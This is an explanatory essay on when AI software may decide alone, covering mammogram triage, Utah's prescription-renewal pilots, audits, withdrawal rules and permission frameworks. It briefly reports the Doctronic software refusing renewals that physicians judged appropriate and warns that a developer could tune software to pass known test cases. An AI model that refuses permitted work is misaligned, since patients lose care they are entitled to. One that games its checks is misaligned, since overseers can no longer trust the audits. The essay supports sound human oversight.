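Radiologists might read the remaining scans better, because they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer. The researchers assume, only as an illustration, that radiologists would find 30 percent of the cancers they had missed in those scans. At the limit of 0.05, that is about 39 of the 129 missed cancers, which is more than the 30 lost. The estimate that a programme could leave 36 percent of scans unread without missing more cancers overall depends on this assumption.

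If radiologists found only 10 percent of them, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before. At about 23 percent, the number of missed cancers would stay the same. At the limit of 0.20, the programme would miss 75 more even if radiologists found all 66. A programme considering the lower limit should therefore measure how much its radiologists improve before it relies on the estimate. The researchers suggest that regulators could require such a study and set the limit so that missed cancers do not increase overall.

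### Weighing the errors and fixing the margin

The researchers call the limit of 0.20 "mathematically optimal" because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which weights a percentage point of each equally. In these data, one point of sensitivity is about nine women with cancer, and one point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy women. Under this formula, leaving about 130 more healthy women's scans unread makes up for missing one more cancer, a trade-off few programmes would accept if asked directly.

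The insurer can avoid a hidden trade-off like this by choosing its weights openly. Suppose it counts a wrongly declined claim as ten times as bad as an overpaid one. Per 10,000 claims, its handlers wrongly decline 40 and overpay 200, while the software wrongly declines 70 and overpays 100. The software makes fewer errors, 170 instead of 240, but its weighted total is 800 instead of 600, so the insurer should not let it decline claims alone. Many small improvements can still offset a rare disaster in a weighted total, so the worst kind of error needs its own limit.

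The non-inferiority margin must also be set before the trial. AITIC's strategy failed its margin for recalls, even though its other results looked good. MASAI's margin allowed a 20 percent rise in interval cancers, from 1.76 to about 2.1 per 1,000 women. In a programme that screens 500,000 women, about 176 more interval cancers would still have counted as "no worse". Such a margin may be reasonable if the time saved does enough good elsewhere, but the people who approve it should see how many extra interval cancers it allows.

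### How many clean cases are enough?

A short run without errors proves little. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 cases without an error, about 47,000 if one error turns up, or about 63,000 if two do. The coding agent that may act alone if it errs less than once in 1,800 commands would have to run about 5,400 without a mistake to show that it meets that limit.

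The calculation assumes that the cases resemble future ones and that they are independent. If 30,000 claims come from one storm, they may test the same few skills repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that the people checking the cases notice every error. If they catch only half, 30,000 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

A small organisation may never collect enough cases to measure the rate of rare and severe errors. It can pool records with others that use the same software on similar cases, limit the harm that one error can do, or keep a person in charge.

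### Running in shadow

Shadow running lets the insurer collect many of these cases before the software can hurt anyone. Handlers decide claims as usual while the software records what it would have done. They shouldn't see its answers, because those could anchor their own.

Suppose the software and the handlers disagree on 300 of 5,000 claims. A panel should decide those 300 without knowing which answer came from the software. If the insurer counts the handler as right, the software can never appear more accurate than the handlers it might replace. The panel should also check a sample of the 4,700 claims on which the software and handlers agreed, since both may have accepted the same forged invoice.

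A shadow run can't show how people will behave once the software acts. The mammogram calculation therefore rests on an assumption about how much radiologists would improve. Fraudsters may also learn which claims the software pays without question. For a coding agent, the run may tell us little after one step, because the agent's next command depends on the result of the previous one. An organisation can let the agent continue in a copy of the system, but the copy has no customers to react to a wrong message.

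### Utah's prescription renewals

A staged release lets the software act on a few cases while people check its work. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

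Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The software compares the label with pharmacy records, asks questions about the patient's health, and either authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may renew about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

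Accounts of the stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the software handled that class alone. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describe a first stage of 250 patients in total and a second of 1,000, whose renewals physicians would check afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians would check only 10 percent of cases in the second stage.

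If 250 patients cover the whole list, there is little more than one patient per drug, and some drugs may have none. Even if all 250 renewals were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. After 1,250 cases without an error, that upper limit would fall to 0.24 percent. With 250 cases in every class, Utah would have at least some evidence about each kind of medicine before the software handled it alone.

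The pilot has moved more slowly than any of these plans suggested. Seven months after the partnership began, it was still in its first stage, with physicians approving every renewal. In May, the state published the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the physicians thought renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

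That 97 percent figure is generous. A second physician could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but it appears that no second physician checked the renewals that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate. Both physicians also relied on information that the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, they might not have known that the patient was dizzy. Both also work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

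The software erred more often on the side of caution. Physicians thought it had been overcautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed on, or about 9 percent of all requests, while about 2 percent of all requests were renewals that neither physician endorsed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier results would not cover approvals in cases that the tested system had refused.

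After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk in the reported disagreements between its software and the physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The published results also don't compare the software with the patients' own doctors, who, according to Doctronic, often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If most renewals happen that way now, the software might be safer than current practice even with a fairly high error rate, but establishing that would require measuring both.

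In October 2026, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, prescribe eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Prescriptions for the next 400 patients are checked weekly, after they go out, and from then on the physician checks at least 10 percent once a month. Even if the physician found no errors for all 500 patients, the error rate could still be 0.6 percent. That may be enough evidence for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be weak evidence for a heart drug. Checking a week later also works better for acne, because a patient can stop using the cream, while a dangerous combination of drugs can cause harm on the first day.

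### Auditing what the machine decides alone

Suppose the insurer's software now decides 200,000 claims a year and gets 0.05 percent of them, or 100 claims, wrong. A random audit of 1 percent covers 2,000 claims and finds one error on average, but more than a third of the time it finds none. If the error rate doubled, the audit would still find no more than one error about 40 percent of the time, so it could easily miss the change.

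The insurer can find more errors with the same 2,000 checks by focusing on the claims most likely to contain them. Suppose a tenth of the claims, such as those just below the limit or from a new repair firm, contain 60 of the 100 errors. If auditors check 1,500 of these claims and 500 of the rest, they should find four or five errors instead of one.

They still need the 500 to find errors in claims that looked safe and to estimate the overall error rate. Each of the 500 represents 360 others, compared with about 13 for each of the 1,500 targeted claims, so one unexpected error among the 500 is a reason to check many more.

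The insurer can also plant test cases by sending the software 200 claims with known faults, such as an altered date or the same photograph used twice, and counting how many it pays. This measures how well the software catches those faults, without waiting for a real fraudster to try them, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real claims. The insurer also has to write new test claims regularly and keep them secret from the developer, which could otherwise tune the software to pass.

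### When to take the decision back

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation should write down which result would lead it to withdraw the software, who can stop it and what happens to the claims in progress. If it waits until something has gone wrong, it will be under pressure to explain the problem away.

Suppose the insurer audits 2,000 random claims a month, about one in eight, and expects one error. It could return all claims to handlers whenever an audit finds four or more errors. Chance alone would trigger this about once in four years. If the error rate rose fivefold, the rule would stop the software in the first month about three times in four. If the rate only doubled, the rule would take about seven months on average to stop it. The insurer could detect a doubling sooner by adding up several months of results.

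A single error of the most serious kind, such as wrongly cancelling the policy of someone whose house has burned down, should be enough to withdraw the software's permission to act, without waiting for three more. If auditors fall behind or the monthly figures don't arrive, the software should also lose its permission until the audits and figures are up to date, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a bad audit result would be to leave the audit unfinished.

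Under their agreement, Utah's AI office or Doctronic may end the state's pilot at any time and for any reason. The agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to resolve the problem. News From The States adds that the office may change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Officials can use this discretion to respond to something nobody expected, but they can also use it to tolerate a poor result in a project they have publicly supported. Patients would be better protected if the agreement also stated an error rate at which the pilot must stop.

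In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of one of its long-running agents and later restored it. An internal pause is comparatively easy because staff can go back to other tools and no customer has to agree. Before restoring a system, the organisation should reproduce the failure, confirm that the new version avoids it, and rerun the old tests in case the repair broke something else. It should then restart at an early stage of release, because a repaired system is partly a new one. Meanwhile, someone should reopen the decisions that the faulty version made, since stopping the software does not help people whose claims it has already declined.

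### Who should set the margin?

The insurer keeps the savings while policyholders bear much of the harm, so it shouldn't set the margin alone. It doesn't have to let policyholders design its software, though.

The Utah Medical Board (2026), the state's medical licensing board, learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the pilot had started. In a letter, it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a clinical assessment because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing each refill. It also said that it had no interest in any company's profits.

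The board has a stake in the outcome because its members' profession could lose work to the software. But its objection identifies a harm that monthly agreement rates would not show. A patient can receive 12 reasonable renewals in a row while the drug slowly becomes the wrong one. The state could limit how many times the software may renew a prescription before the patient sees a clinician, and Doctronic promises such limits for each drug in its proposal.

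Utah has since changed how it makes these decisions. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and formed a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before getting permission, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has set up a network of outside evaluators. These changes are improvements because the people who judge the results no longer all work for the company that profits from them.

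Patients need more than a chance to comment. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, ask whether patients' views are only advisory or can force a review or delay a purchase. They point out that feedback after a system is in use can't correct the risk thresholds its designers chose earlier. An insurer could give a panel of policyholders the published margin and audit results, along with the power to demand an independent audit. This would be much less demanding than the democratic approval Green wants for government algorithms, though a government that can compel people should meet his higher standard.

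The agreement also affects who is blamed for errors. Each renewal carries a clinician's name, but Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber. This keeps them from taking the blame for errors they had little control over. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability. If it is unclear who would pay for an error, the company can't be relied on to consider the full harm when it proposes a threshold.

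### Separating permission from ability

Organisations tend to give a system more authority as it becomes more capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the two separately. It describes two systems in use at ExxonMobil, the oil company where Zheng, Dong and their colleagues all work. Each system has a capability level from 1 to 5 and a permission level on a matching scale. Capability sets the highest permission a system could have, and the company then lowers that permission until the risk is acceptable.

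One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole repairs unsupervised (level 4), but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the important steps (level 3). The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (level 3), but it is only allowed to advise (level 2), because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well.

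This separation lets the company lower a system's permission without having to argue that the system has become worse. An insurer could likewise send claims back to handlers because it is short of auditors, even if the software works as well as ever. But the scale only records a decision about permission and doesn't show how to reach it. Zheng and colleagues leave the main question, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaire, and they give no error rates for either system.

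*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permission directly to evidence, each piece of which must be both valid and applicable to the present situation. Suppose a developer tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices then swing wildly, the tests remain valid but no longer apply, so the agent may lose permission to trade alone until a person approves its orders or new evidence supports restoring it. The agent can regain permission, but never beyond the limit set by whoever authorised it.

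The insurer could use the same rule after a flood. If it tested the software only on ordinary leaks, a sudden rise in claims from one river valley should send those claims to handlers and stop any payments waiting to go out. Shajari's system stops pending actions by numbering each change in permission and rejecting any action approved under an old number. He has tested it only in simulated trading and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general. The system also depends on someone having listed the conditions under which the evidence applies, which is harder to do for a new way of forging invoices than for a flood.

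### New versions and permissions that grow

Any change to the model, its instructions, its data or its tools can weaken the old evidence. But retesting everything after each small change would be expensive and might discourage a company from fixing errors.

The FDA's compromise for medical AI is the predetermined change control plan. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one. For software that leaves mammograms unread if they score below a cutoff, the plan should include a new count of the cancers among them. This approach suits regular updates, but it relies on the manufacturer's own tests and its ability to predict what changes it will need.

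Several acceptable changes can also add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the handlers' error rate is 3 percent and the margin is one percentage point. The first version of the software passes with an error rate of 3.9 percent. If the insurer compares each new version with the previous one, the second can pass at 4.8 percent and the third at 5.7. The insurer should compare every version with the original 3 percent, or with handlers who still decide similar claims.

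Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding that they should. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after a customer has adopted it, and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did. A stage that ends automatically after 250 cases has a similar weakness, because it ends regardless of how those cases went. Defaults can also widen permissions, as when auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal setting within months and reached users who had never chosen it.

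Utah's newer agreements are stricter on this point. August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. An insurer could go further and make each permission expire after a year unless someone signs a renewal, so that software everyone has forgotten about loses its authority.

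### People who can still do the work

All of these withdrawal rules assume that people can take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

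These were experienced doctors, so the result is worrying if the software caused it. But the study was observational, and critics have suggested other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired. In the later period, even doctors who used the software found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that more easily than a loss of skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested all of them without it, would give a clearer answer.

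Even if people keep their skills, there may be too few of them to take the work back. At 20 minutes per claim, deciding 200,000 claims a year takes about 42 full-time handlers. An insurer that has let nearly all of its handlers go can't return the claims to people, even if its withdrawal rule requires it.

It could instead send a random tenth of the claims to handlers who never see the software's answer. This would keep about four handlers in practice and give the insurer a new measure of human performance every year. Four handlers can't do the work of 42, so the insurer also needs a plan for the claims they can't get to if the software stops. It might pay small claims provisionally and correct them later, give the handlers the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, and tell the other claimants how long they will wait. A hospital can't provisionally clear a mammogram. If it leaves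 most scans to the software, it needs an agreement with other hospitals to read them when the software stops, and it should rehearse this to find out whether they can.
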